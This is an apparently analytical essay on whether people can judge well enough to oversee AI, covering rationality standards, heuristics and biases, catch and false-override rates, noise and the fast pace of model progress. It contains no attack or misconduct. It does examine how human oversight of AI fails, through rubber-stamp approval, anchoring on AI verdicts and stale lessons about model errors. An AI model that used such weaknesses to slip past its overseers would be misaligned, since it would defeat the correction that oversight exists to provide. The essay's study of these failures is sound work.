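# Human Judgement Alongside Advanced AI: Whether People Can Keep Making Sound Decisions, and What Human Error Means for Human Oversight

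## The question, and what rational decision and human oversight mean

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having people monitor an AI system, with the power to correct, override or stop it. Hospitals, banks and software companies use it as a safeguard, and some laws require it. Oversight depends on people being able to tell, often enough to matter, whether a machine's proposal is wrong. Research on human judgement gives reasons to doubt that they can, and the doubt grows as AI supplies more of the answers people act on.

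Suppose a radiologist uses software that checks head scans for bleeding in the brain. The software highlights suspect regions on each scan and gives a probability of haemorrhage. She looks at the scan, agrees or disagrees, and signs the report. By four in the afternoon she has signed eighty reports, and as far as she could tell the software was right on nearly all of them. It marks the next scan as clear. Patients are waiting, and she can sign in two seconds or study the image for five minutes.

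Her afternoon raises three questions. Do people decide well now, with or without such software? Will they decide well when an AI suggests an answer for most of their choices? If they will not, should the hospital still require her signature as a safeguard? It might still be worth requiring, because even a poor judge may catch errors that nobody else would. The answers depend on what "deciding well" means. There are at least three standards for it, and the same act can meet one and fail another.

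### Three standards of rational decision

Consistency requires that a person's beliefs and preferences fit together. For choices, the usual test is expected utility. List the possible outcomes $o$ of an action $a$, multiply the value $u$ of each by its probability, and add up the products:

$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,u(o)$$

A rational agent takes the action with the highest expected value. Suppose the radiologist thinks there is a 10% chance that a scan hides a bleed, and that missing a bleed would be 50 times as bad as the inconvenience of a second scan that would settle the matter. If that inconvenience counts as a loss of 1, skipping the second scan has an expected loss of 0.10 × 50 = 5. If she skips it, she acts against her own beliefs and values, even if the patient turns out to have no bleed.

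John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that anyone whose preferences meet three conditions chooses as if maximising such a sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* lists the conditions as ordering, continuity and independence. Ordering means that the person can rank any two gambles, and that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. Continuity means that no outcome is infinitely better than another. Independence means that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble does not change their ranking.

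The matching test for beliefs is Bayes' rule, which gives how much new evidence should change a probability. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman illustrated it with a cab involved in a hit-and-run accident at night, in a city where 85% of cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness who identifies cab colours correctly 80% of the time says the cab was Blue. If both companies' cabs are equally accident-prone, then in 100 such accidents the witness would say "Blue" correctly 12 times (80% of 15) and wrongly 17 times (20% of 85). The probability that the cab was Blue is therefore 12/29, or about 41%, whereas someone who ignored how few cabs are Blue might answer 80%.

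A person's judgements can be consistent with one another and still all be wrong. Accuracy is a different standard, which compares a judgement with the world, for example by checking whether a patient diagnosed with a bleed actually had one. The psychologist Kenneth Hammond distinguished coherence criteria, which test consistency, from correspondence criteria, which test accuracy, and wanted researchers to accept both equally, as Dunwoody (2009) recounts in *Introduction to the special issue*.

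Accuracy can be a misleading measure when the thing to be detected is rare. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, fewer than 3% of credit-card transactions are fraudulent, so a method that passes every transaction is right more than 97% of the time but never catches a fraud. Scoring a radiologist by the share of reports she gets right has the same problem, since most scans are clear.

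Neither standard takes into account the resources that thinking uses. The statistician Leonard Savage noticed that a person who must bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. The third standard is good use of limited resources. It grew out of Herbert Simon's work on bounded rationality, which is decision-making by agents with limited time, information and computing power. Someone who rents the first flat that is good enough, without viewing every flat in the city, does well by this standard. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, adopt a stricter version from computer science, in which a program is "bounded-optimal" for a given machine if no other program that the machine could run would do better. They apply the same test to human minds. By this test, a mistaken judgement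 is beyond criticism if every other method the person could have used would have done worse on average.

Whether a decision is rational also depends on whose resources and benefits are counted. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can hand a task to an AI and then choose how hard to check the result. In its illustrative settings, the worker gains 8 from success and loses 6 from failure, a difference of 14. The employer gains 14 or loses 12, a difference of 26, and bears only three-tenths of the burden of the worker's effort. Suppose a check takes 1 unit of the worker's effort and raises the chance of success by five percentage points. The worker's expected benefit is 0.05 × 14 = 0.7, which is less than the effort required, so the worker skips the check. The employer's expected benefit would have been 0.05 × 26 = 1.3, for a burden of 0.3.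 Skipping the check is therefore a rational use of the worker's limited resources, even though it lets the employer down.

### How one act can pass one standard and fail another

*Bounded Rationality* adds that meeting one of these standards can get in the way of meeting another. *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* gives an example with three cars. Car A costs $19,000 and has a safety rating of 4 stars, car B costs $18,600 and has 2.5 stars, and car C costs $17,800 and has 1 star. A buyer picks the cheaper car unless the prices differ by less than $1,000, in which case she picks the safer one. She therefore picks A over B and B over C for safety, but C over A because it is $1,200 cheaper. Her preferences are circular, which violates the ordering condition.

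She could be consistent by always taking the cheaper car, however small the saving, but she would then give up any amount of safety to save a dollar. The inconsistent rule is the better way to buy a car. The paper argues that redescribing her choices, for example by saying that she changed her mind between them, doesn't remove the inconsistency. I think consistency still has some value here, because with enough time she could weigh price and safety on a single scale and choose both consistently and well. Being consistent conflicts with choosing well for people who need a quick rule.

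Following an AI produces a similar split between an accurate record and good reasoning. Suppose the radiologist's software is wrong 3% of the time when it reports a scan as clear. On scan eighty-one she notices a faint shadow, of a kind that appears on 80% of the bleeds the software misses and on 1% of the scans that really are clear. Out of 1,000 "clear" reports, 30 miss a bleed, and the shadow appears on 24 of those scans and on about 10 of the other 970. Given the shadow, the chance that the software is wrong is about 70%. If she signs anyway because the software is usually right, she breaks Bayes' rule by ignoring evidence she has seen. Yet if she signs all 1,000 reports this way, 970 of them will be correct, which may be more than she would manage alone.

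Blind following can be well reasoned. A radiologist who has studied the software's record on patients like hers, and found that her own corrections do more harm than good, has an argument for signing its reports unchanged. A radiologist who signs them out of habit has no such argument, and her accuracy depends entirely on the software. If the hospital buys a new scanner and the software's error rate rises from 3% to 15%, her error rate rises with it, and nothing in the way she works would alert her.

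### What counts as human oversight

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. Because it is deliberate, an organisation has to give someone the job and train them for it, and a bystander who happens to notice a mistake does not count.

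Human oversight takes several forms, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual terms for them. A person "in the loop" approves each decision before it takes effect. A person "on the loop" monitors the system as it runs and steps in when something looks wrong. A person "over the loop" sets the objectives and reviews performance in aggregate, for instance by comparing a month of the software's reports with what surgeons later found. Approving each decision gives the tightest control over individual cases but is the slowest. Aggregate review can cover a vast number of cases, but it comes too late to help a patient whose bleed the software missed in the first week.

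Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, think that the prepositions hide the important difference, which is causal. Some processes yield no decision without a person's contribution, while others run by default and a person can change their course. Software that acts only once a person approves may look nearly the same on the screen as software that acts unless a person vetoes it within ten seconds, but if the person falls asleep, only the second kind will keep acting.

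Baum and Laux also distinguish kinds of human control by their timing. People can intervene in real time, review a system periodically to change its future behaviour, or set limits in advance and revise them later. One car can combine several of these arrangements. It may prompt the driver to confirm each lane change, choose a route that the driver can override, and brake in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene, although a person can adjust the sensitivity of the brakes beforehand.

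On Baum and Laux's account, a person who must click "approve" for every decision, and does so without judging, is a component of the process rather than an overseer. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, takes a similar view in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It argues that if an operator accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it, the process is in effect automated, even where a human has the final word.

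Baum and Laux reserve "oversight" for the switch, and treat an approver who also supervises as one person in two roles. It is simpler to count approval as a form of oversight whenever the approver can judge the proposal and refuse it. The choice of words matters little, since the protection comes from the capacity to judge and intervene on either usage.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) divides that capacity into four parts, taken from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz and colleagues, 2024): causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. This means the overseer must be able to change the outcome, know enough to see when to change it, be in a fit state to act on that knowledge, and want to do the job properly. The radiologist has causal power because she can rewrite the report, and she can look at the scan itself. After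 eighty scans, her self-control is less certain. If the hospital pays her by the number of reports she signs, her intentions may not fit the task either.

### The user and the overseer

A user takes an AI's advice to get something done, while an overseer protects other people from the AI's errors. Gaube and colleagues place these roles in separate layers. In their version of the brain-scan case, the clinicians who read the software's flags and decide on treatment belong to the task layer. The oversight layer contains a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses and a safety officer who checks whether the software is gradually getting worse. One person may fill both roles. A radiologist does so when she uses the software to reach a diagnosis but also overrides its mistakes and reports the pattern to those who can fix it.

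Good judgement requires different things of a user and an overseer. A user may reasonably accept the AI's answer to a question beyond her competence, as she would a specialist's. An overseer who always accepts the AI's answer contributes nothing, however good the answers are, because the patients would be just as safe without her. A user is also free to accept risks to herself, but an overseer doesn't have that freedom when the risks fall on others.

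AI agents, systems that carry out many steps of a task on their own, blur the roles. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe users who approve one prompt after another so that the agent can continue. A programmer who asks an agent to repair software wants the repair finished, but she also has to judge whether the next command might delete files or expose private data. Nobody trained her for that second job or gave her time for it, whereas Gaube and colleagues have in mind oversight that is deliberately assigned.

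### Error rate, catch rate and false override rate

Three quantities describe how an overseer and an AI perform together. The AI error rate, p, is the probability that the AI's output or proposed action is wrong. The catch rate, h, is the probability that the overseer overrides the AI when it is wrong. The false override rate, f, is the probability that she overrides it when it is right. If p is 5%, 50 out of 1,000 proposals are wrong. An overseer whose h is 60% stops 30 of them and lets 20 through. If her f is 4%, she also blocks 38 of the 950 correct ones. The 20 errors she lets through are cases of over-reliance, and the 38 needless overrides are cases of under-reliance.

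Researchers borrow h and f from signal detection theory, the study of how observers tell a signal from background noise, where they are called the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Neither means much alone. Someone who rejects everything has a catch rate and a false override rate of 100%, while someone who approves everything scores zero on both. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out that a test of checking skill that scores only hits rewards suspicion. Using both rates, one can measure how well an overseer tells good proposals from bad ones separately from how readily she says no in general.

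A high h and a low f don't show whether the overseer reasoned well. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which uses language models as overseers, therefore also records "right-reason hits", where the overseer rejects a faulty proposal and correctly identifies the fault. How much f is worth accepting for a higher h depends on the stakes. A needless second look at a scan takes the radiologist five minutes, but a missed bleed can kill the patient, so she should tolerate far more false alarms than someone who checks an AI's restaurant bookings.

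## What research on bounded rationality shows about human error

An overseer's catch rate depends on how people judge in practice. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon saw no evidence that people facing a choice of any complexity make, or could make, the calculations economists had long assumed. The economists' "economic man" knew his options, ranked all outcomes consistently and calculated which option would serve him best. Simon instead proposed a theory of bounded rationality, which got that name two years later, according to Competition Policy International, which has reprinted the paper.

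### Stopping at a good-enough option

One of Simon's examples is a person selling a house. She decides that $15,000 or more would be satisfactory, which makes $15,000 her aspiration level. Offers arrive one at a time, and she accepts the first that reaches this level, without having to work out the best price the house could fetch. Her aspiration level rises if satisfactory offers are easy to find, but falls if she finds none, so she eventually gets an offer she will accept.

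A perfect seller would need to know the odds of every future offer. Suppose she gets one offer a week, equally likely to be $10,000, $15,000 or $20,000, and must sell by the end of the third week. In week three she will take whatever comes, which is worth $15,000 on average. In week two she should refuse $10,000 but can accept $15,000, which makes reaching week two worth $16,667 on average. In week one she should turn down $15,000 and hold out for $20,000. Simon derives the general rule that the lowest acceptable offer on any day equals the price the seller can expect to get later if she refuses. His ordinary seller starts with a high price, watches the offers come in and adjusts, without calculating any probabilities.

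Stopping at the first satisfactory option can greatly reduce the number of possibilities a person has to examine. Simon estimated that eight moves by each player in the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ legal sequences. A player who looks only for a clearly winning position, and stops on finding a move that forces one, has far fewer to examine. In two positions Simon tried, fewer than 100 sequences were enough.

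The 1955 paper concentrates on the chooser and leaves the environment for a sequel. In 1990 Simon compared a person's computing ability and the structure of the task to the two blades of a pair of scissors. Nobody can explain how scissors cut by studying only one blade. The house seller's rule works well if offers keep coming and resemble one another, but it may lead her to sell too cheaply if the first few buyers are always bargain hunters.

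### Heuristics and biases

In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman argued that people judge probabilities and quantities by relying on a few heuristics, simple rules that ignore part of the available information. They considered these rules "quite useful" in general, but showed that they also produce biases, or errors in a predictable direction. They compared heuristics to the way people judge distance partly by how sharp an object looks, which usually works but makes them overestimate distances in poor visibility.

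Anchoring is the best-known example. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of each group to get a number between 0 and 100. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then asked for an estimate. People who saw the wheel stop at 10 gave a median estimate of 25%, compared with 45% for people who saw it stop at 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people start from the number in front of them and adjust it too little.

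An anchor can also come from a person's own unfinished calculation. High-school students had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, which equals 40,320. Their median answer was 2,250. Other students, who saw the same product written from 1 up to 8, gave a median of 512. Both groups had presumably multiplied the first few numbers and guessed upwards from there.

Base-rate neglect means paying too little attention to how common something is. In one experiment, people read short personality sketches and judged how likely each was to describe an engineer. One group believed the sketches came from 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other group believed the reverse. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a sketch described an engineer should have been 5.44 times as high in the first group, but the two groups gave almost the same answers. With no sketch, the groups correctly answered 70%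 and 30%. When they read about Dick, a married man of 30 who was able, motivated and popular with his colleagues, both groups said 50%, although nothing in the sketch suggested either profession.

Framing affects choices. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked 152 students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. The first would save 200. The second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most students (72%) chose the first programme. Another 155 students read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths, so that under the first one "400 people will die", and only 22% chose it.

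This looks plainly inconsistent, since saving 200 people out of 600 means losing 400. The psychologist David Mandel has objected that people may take "200 people will be saved" to mean "at least 200". The two descriptions would then differ, and it would not be a mistake to respond to them differently. His objection may explain part of the shift, but it does not explain anchoring or the judgements about Dick.

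People seldom discover these errors for themselves. A person could check her confidence by recording how often the events she calls 90% likely happen, but Tversky and Kahneman point out that people don't naturally keep such a tally. In most of the studies they cite, people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true value, but the true value fell outside about 30% of the time. A radiologist who feels sure of her corrections is also unlikely to discover her errors unless someone tells her what happened to the patients.

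### What doctors make of a positive test

Neglecting base rates does most damage when the thing to be detected is rare. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, use an example from breast-cancer screening. Of the women who attend, 1% have cancer. The test detects 80% of cancers, but it also gives a positive result for 9.6% of women without cancer. For a woman who has tested positive, Bayes' rule gives:

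$$P(\text{cancer} \mid \text{positive}) = \frac{0.01 \times 0.80}{0.01 \times 0.80 + 0.99 \times 0.096} \approx 0.078$$

Her chance of having cancer is about 7.8%. The physician David Eddy gave 100 doctors a nearly identical problem, and 95 of them answered between 70% and 80%. They had probably confused the chance that a woman with cancer tests positive with the chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer. Eddy's study was informal and he didn't specify who the doctors were, but other studies have found similar errors. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (2004), in *How to Improve the Diagnostic Inferences of Medical Experts*, describe one in which 60 doctors and students at Harvard Medical School considered a disease affecting 1 person in 1,000 and a test with a 5% false-alarm rate. The right answer was about 2%, assuming that the test misses almost no cases. Eleven people gave that answer, while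 27 said 95%.

Hoffrage and Gigerenzer gave four diagnostic problems to each of 48 German physicians, who had practised for 14 years on average. When the problems used percentages, the physicians reasoned correctly in 10% of cases. Gigerenzer reports in an article for the Association for Psychological Science that their most frequent answer to the breast-cancer problem was 90%.

Health counsellors can pass such mistakes on to patients. One of Hoffrage and Gigerenzer's team went to 20 German public health centres as a client and asked what a positive HIV test would mean for a heterosexual man in no known risk group. Fifteen of the 20 counsellors said it would be 99.9% or 100% certain that he was infected. The true chance was about 50%, because at the infection and error rates of the time, 10,000 such men would include one infected man, who would almost certainly test positive, and one uninfected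 man who would also test positive.

### Counting people instead of multiplying percentages

Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist and the leading critic of the heuristics-and-biases programme, thinks much of the difficulty comes from stating the problem in percentages. He and Hoffrage point out that a pocket calculator produces garbage if someone enters numbers in a notation it wasn't built for, but that doesn't show it can't multiply. They rewrote the screening problem as counts of people. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, 95 also test positive. So 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer.

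Gigerenzer and Hoffrage call such counts natural frequencies, because an experienced doctor without any books would collect them by remembering her patients. The counts already include the base rate, so she doesn't need to consider it separately. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 15 problems of this kind to 60 students in Salzburg. The students got 16% of the solutions right with the usual three percentages and 46% with natural frequencies. In a shorter version, which stated directly how many people had both the disease and a positive test, they got 28% right with percentages and 50% with natural frequencies. A solution counted as correct only if the number was right and the student's notes showed a valid method.

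The 48 physicians also improved, from 10% correct with percentages to 46% with natural frequencies. On the breast-cancer problem alone, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) report a rise from 8% to 46%. One physician, a 59-year-old director of a university clinic, added the detection rate to the false-alarm rate when working with percentages and got 90%. He told the interviewer to test his daughter, a medical student, instead. When the next two problems used natural frequencies, he said "But that's so easy" and solved both.

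Later work found smaller gains from natural frequencies. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, cite a meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs (2017) in which people solved an average of 4% of problems stated in probabilities and 24% of those stated in natural frequencies. Weber and his co-authors investigated why most people still fail, and found that many convert the natural frequencies back into percentages, probably because school taught them to calculate that way. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, found among 342 students that natural frequencies helped mainly those already good with numbers.

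Researchers also disagree about why the counts help. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage suspect that human minds evolved to deal with counts, since percentages are a recent invention. But they also show that counts make the arithmetic easier, which could explain the improvement by itself. Their results with medical students favour this second explanation. The students reasoned correctly 18% of the time with the usual three percentages, 50% with percentages that needed less calculation, and 57% with the fuller set of counts.

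### When simple rules beat complex ones

Gigerenzer makes a bolder claim as well: a simple rule can be more accurate than a complex one, even for someone with unlimited time. The reason is statistical. Suppose a method estimates some quantity from a sample of data. Its average squared error has two parts:

$$\text{expected squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is how far a method's estimates are from the truth on average. Variance is how much those estimates would change with a different sample. A complex method can fit the world more closely, which lowers its bias, but it also fits chance patterns in its sample, which raises its variance.

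A courier wants to know how long deliveries to a certain street take on average. She knows that the average for the whole city is 30 minutes. The street's true average is 33 minutes, and single deliveries vary around it with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. If she uses the city average, her error is always 3 minutes, or 9 when squared. If she averages the deliveries she has made to that street, her estimate has no bias, so its expected squared error is its variance, which is 100 divided by the number of deliveries. After five deliveries that is 20, so the crude rule of using the city average is better. After 50 it is 2, and she should use her average for the street.

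DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared 14 methods for choosing an ideal investment portfolio with the rule of splitting money equally among the available assets. None of the 14 consistently did better than the equal split. For a portfolio of 25 assets, they calculated that the standard optimising method would need about 3,000 months of data to outperform it.

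This defence doesn't cover every bias. Ignoring information helps when using it would mean estimating something from too little data. A doctor who knows that 1% of the women have cancer has nothing to estimate, so ignoring that figure doesn't make her more accurate.

### Biases as economical thinking

Resource-rational analysis offers another defence. Lieder and Griffiths ask which strategy $s$, out of the set $S$ that a given mind can carry out, yields the highest expected utility after subtracting the cost of thinking:

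$$s^* = \arg\max_{s \in S}\big(\mathbb{E}[u \mid s] - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost} \mid s]\big)$$

Anchoring follows from this if people reach an estimate through a series of corrections. Suppose a woman starts 40 points away from the answer her knowledge supports, and each correction halves the remaining distance. A correction is worth her time and effort only if it removes more than 3 points of error. The first correction removes 20 points, the second 10 and the third 5. A fourth would remove only 2.5, so she does best to stop after the third, with her estimate still 5 points from that answer on the side she started from.

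More generally, let $d$ be the starting distance and $r$ the share of the distance that remains after each correction. After $n$ corrections the error is $dr^n$. If each point of error costs $k$ and each correction costs $c$, one more correction is worth making only while

$$k\,(1-r)\,d\,r^n > c$$

As long as thinking costs anything, this condition fails before the error reaches zero, so some pull towards the anchor always remains.

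She does not know how far the anchor is from the true answer, so she has to decide how many corrections to make based on how many are usually worth the effort. Three corrections, each halving the distance, leave her 5 points short if the anchor was 40 points away and 10 points short if it was 80 away, so more distant anchors distort her answer more. This fits the wheel-of-fortune result, in which the two anchors were 55 points apart and the median answers were 20 points apart, about the gap that one or two halvings would leave.

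Theorists can make almost any error look rational if they see the results before deciding how much to penalize thinking. To test the account, an experimenter has to set the penalties for time and error and check whether people's errors change as predicted. In the example, doubling the penalty for error makes a fourth correction worthwhile and cuts the remaining error to 2.5 points. Anchoring should therefore weaken as the penalty for error rises and strengthen as the penalty for taking time rises.

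Tversky and Kahneman's finding that payment made no difference counts against this theory. Lieder, Griffiths, Huys and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, varied the penalties for errors and for time separately. They found, as the theory predicts, that people adjusted more when errors were penalised more heavily and less when time was. This happened whether the anchor came from the experimenter or from the participants themselves. A defender of the theory could say that the people watching the wheel didn't know which way to adjust, so extra effort would have been wasted, but that further assumption needs its own test.

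Particular models of this kind can fail. The general claim is that people use their minds well, given certain assumptions about the effort thinking takes and the strategies available. This is much harder to refute, because a theorist can always revise those assumptions. It is better to treat the claim as a way of generating models than as a discovery about people.

### Noise

Biases push most people's judgements in the same direction. Judgements of the same case can also scatter, and Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) argue in *Noise* that organisations badly underestimate this scatter. Their noise audit measures it by having several professionals judge the same cases independently. The audit doesn't require knowing the right answers, because it measures only how much the judgements differ.

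At one insurance company, underwriters set premiums for the same realistic cases. Executives expected two underwriters to typically differ by about 10%. The median difference was 55% of the pair's average, as when one underwriter asks for $9,500 and another for $16,700. These errors don't cancel out, because the company loses customers when a premium is too high and loses money when it is too low.

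The formula for bias and variance applies here too, with noise in place of variance. Suppose a team's premiums are $1,000 too high on average and scatter with a standard deviation of $3,000. In millions of squared dollars, bias contributes 1 to the total error and noise contributes 9. If the company removed the bias, it would cut the total from 10 to 9. Averaging four independent quotes for each case would halve the scatter and cut the total from 10 to 3.25, but would leave the bias unchanged.

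Doctors show both kinds of error at once. Gigerenzer (2011) gave 160 gynaecologists a version of the screening problem in which the right answer is about 9%. Sixty per cent answered 80% to 90%, and 19% answered 1%. Whether a woman leaves such a consultation alarmed or reassured therefore depends heavily on which doctor she sees.

### Which findings held up

Many well-known results in psychology have failed when other researchers repeated the experiments, but several findings on judgement have held up. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Klein, Ratliff and colleagues repeated 12 studies, covering 13 effects, with 6,344 participants in 36 samples. Ten of the effects replicated consistently, including anchoring, the framing of the disease problem, and the sunk-cost effect, in which people are more inclined to sit through a freezing football match if they paid for the ticket.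 Two effects of subtle cues did not replicate. Exposure to the American flag did not make people more conservative, and a faint picture of money did not make them more supportive of the existing social system.

A larger project, *Many labs 2* (2018), had less success, with 15 of 28 findings (54%) producing a statistically significant effect in the original direction. *Mass Pre-Registered Replications Project of Classic Findings in Judgment and Decision-Making* (Feldman, 2019) reports 23 successful replications, 3 partly successful, 6 inconclusive and 7 probable failures. A named bias therefore deserves some suspicion until someone has repeated the experiment, but the best-known ones have mostly been replicated. Most of these experiments use short questionnaires, and they don't show how large the same biases are in a clinic or a bank.

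Klein and colleagues also found that their results depended mainly on which effect they were testing, and that it made little difference whether people took part in a laboratory or online, or inside or outside the United States.

### How far error depends on the task

Changing the task itself can make a large difference to how often people make errors. In the 1981 paper, Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices together. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people (73%) picked the sure gain and the risky loss. Together, these give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options they rejected give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better whatever happens. When 86 other people saw the two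 combinations already added up, all chose the better one.

Ambiguous wording can't explain the errors here, and people with a fixed level of irrationality would not have improved so much just because someone did the addition for them. The physicians who did better with natural frequencies had not become cleverer between problems either. Experience alone doesn't remove such errors, because it trains intuition well only where the world is regular and feedback is prompt.

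An overseer's catch rate therefore depends on both the person and the task, and whoever designs the task can change it. The radiologist needed Bayes' rule to work out what a faint shadow on a "clear" scan meant. If the screen had instead shown that 24 of the last 34 "clear" scans with this kind of shadow turned out to contain a bleed, she could have seen at once that she should look again. A screen can also make her judgement worse by showing the software's verdict before she has looked at the scan, because she may anchor on that verdict.

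## Why fast technological change makes judgement less reliable

A heuristic works because it fits the situations in which people use it, so a good heuristic can become a bad one when those situations change. The courier who assumed that her street took the city average of 30 minutes did well while it really took 33. If a bridge closes and the street now takes 45, she reasons as well as before, but her estimate is off by 15 minutes instead of 3. Even the average of her first five deliveries since the closure would almost certainly be closer.

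### When experience deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while the psychologist Gary Klein studied fire commanders who made good decisions within seconds. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they set out when a professional's intuition deserves trust. The environment must be regular, with cues that reliably go with particular outcomes, and the person must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

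A regular environment can still be uncertain. Poker players don't know the next card, but they can become skilled because the odds stay the same. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who believed he could sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He tested his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. His apparent success gave him reason to feel confident, but Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is sound.

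Kahneman later contrasted anaesthetists, who soon see the effects of what they do, with radiologists, who seldom hear about the diseases they missed. The radiologist in the earlier example therefore already had poor feedback before her hospital bought any software.

### A lesson learned on a 2024 chatbot

Suppose an accountant starts using a chatbot in 2024 and finds that it often gets calculations wrong but seldom misreads a document. She has time to check half of its answers, so she checks the calculations. Out of 50 calculations and 50 summaries, it gets 20 calculations and 2 summaries wrong, and she catches all 20 wrong calculations. By 2026 she has a newer model and gives it longer, harder documents. It gets 1 calculation and 5 summaries wrong, and she still checks only the calculations. The AI makes 6 errors instead of 22, but her catch rate has fallen from 91% to 17%, and 5 errors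 reach her clients instead of 2.

Real models change as fast as the one in her invented example. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the best score on a test of simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document, rose from 24.5% to 72.6% in about a year. On professional cybersecurity problems, it rose from 35% to 82%. People who learned at the start of 2025 that AI usually failed at such tasks were right, but this was no longer true by December.

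Abilities also differ from one model to another. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at mathematics but trailed it at software engineering (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). They differ between tasks too. In November 2026 a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Yet when Hong tried six models on Epoch AI's own office work, none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had models design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Someone who stopped checking an AI's work after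 hearing about the proof would also be applying a lesson where it doesn't hold.

Feedback gets slower as models improve. The accountant discovers an error only if she checks the answer or a client complains. If the AI's error rate is $p$, the number of answers $n$ she must check to have a 95% chance of meeting at least one error satisfies

$$1 - (1-p)^n \geq 0.95$$

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, an accountant testing a model needs to check 14 answers if its error rate is 20%, 99 if it is 3%, and 299 if it is 1%. At ten checks a week, 299 answers take about thirty weeks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) points out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. At that pace, two newer models could arrive before the accountant sees a single error from the one she is studying, and she would learn little from one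 error about where the others are.

She might do better to learn how fast the models improve, since that rate may be steadier than any particular fault. She could then expect the AI to be able to do a task now that it almost managed last year. But she would have to project growth, which people do badly.

### Underestimating steady doubling

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate how large a quantity will become if it keeps multiplying at a steady rate. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every six months. After $t$ months it has reached $2^{t/6}$. Someone who draws a straight line through the first doubling expects it to gain 1 every six months, which gives $1 + t/6$. After a year the true value is 4 and the straight-line estimate is 3, a gap that may seem too small to matter. After two years the true value is 16 and the estimate is 5, and after four years they are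 256 and 9.

Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, showed people series of rising numbers and asked them to estimate later values. It was not unusual for two-thirds of them to give less than a tenth of the correct answer. Explaining exponential growth beforehand didn't help, and neither did daily experience with things that grow. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, found that households with more of this bias borrowed more and saved less, even after allowing for many other differences. The bias could plausibly cause this, because someone who expects savings to grow in a straight line will underestimate what they can earn, but the correlation doesn't prove that it does.

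METR measures AI progress by the 50% time horizon, which has grown roughly exponentially. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an AI is expected to succeed half the time. Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) reports that this horizon historically doubled about every 210 days, but every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. Even a person who understood exponential growth perfectly would have predicted too little progress if they had assumed that the horizon would keep doubling every 210 days.

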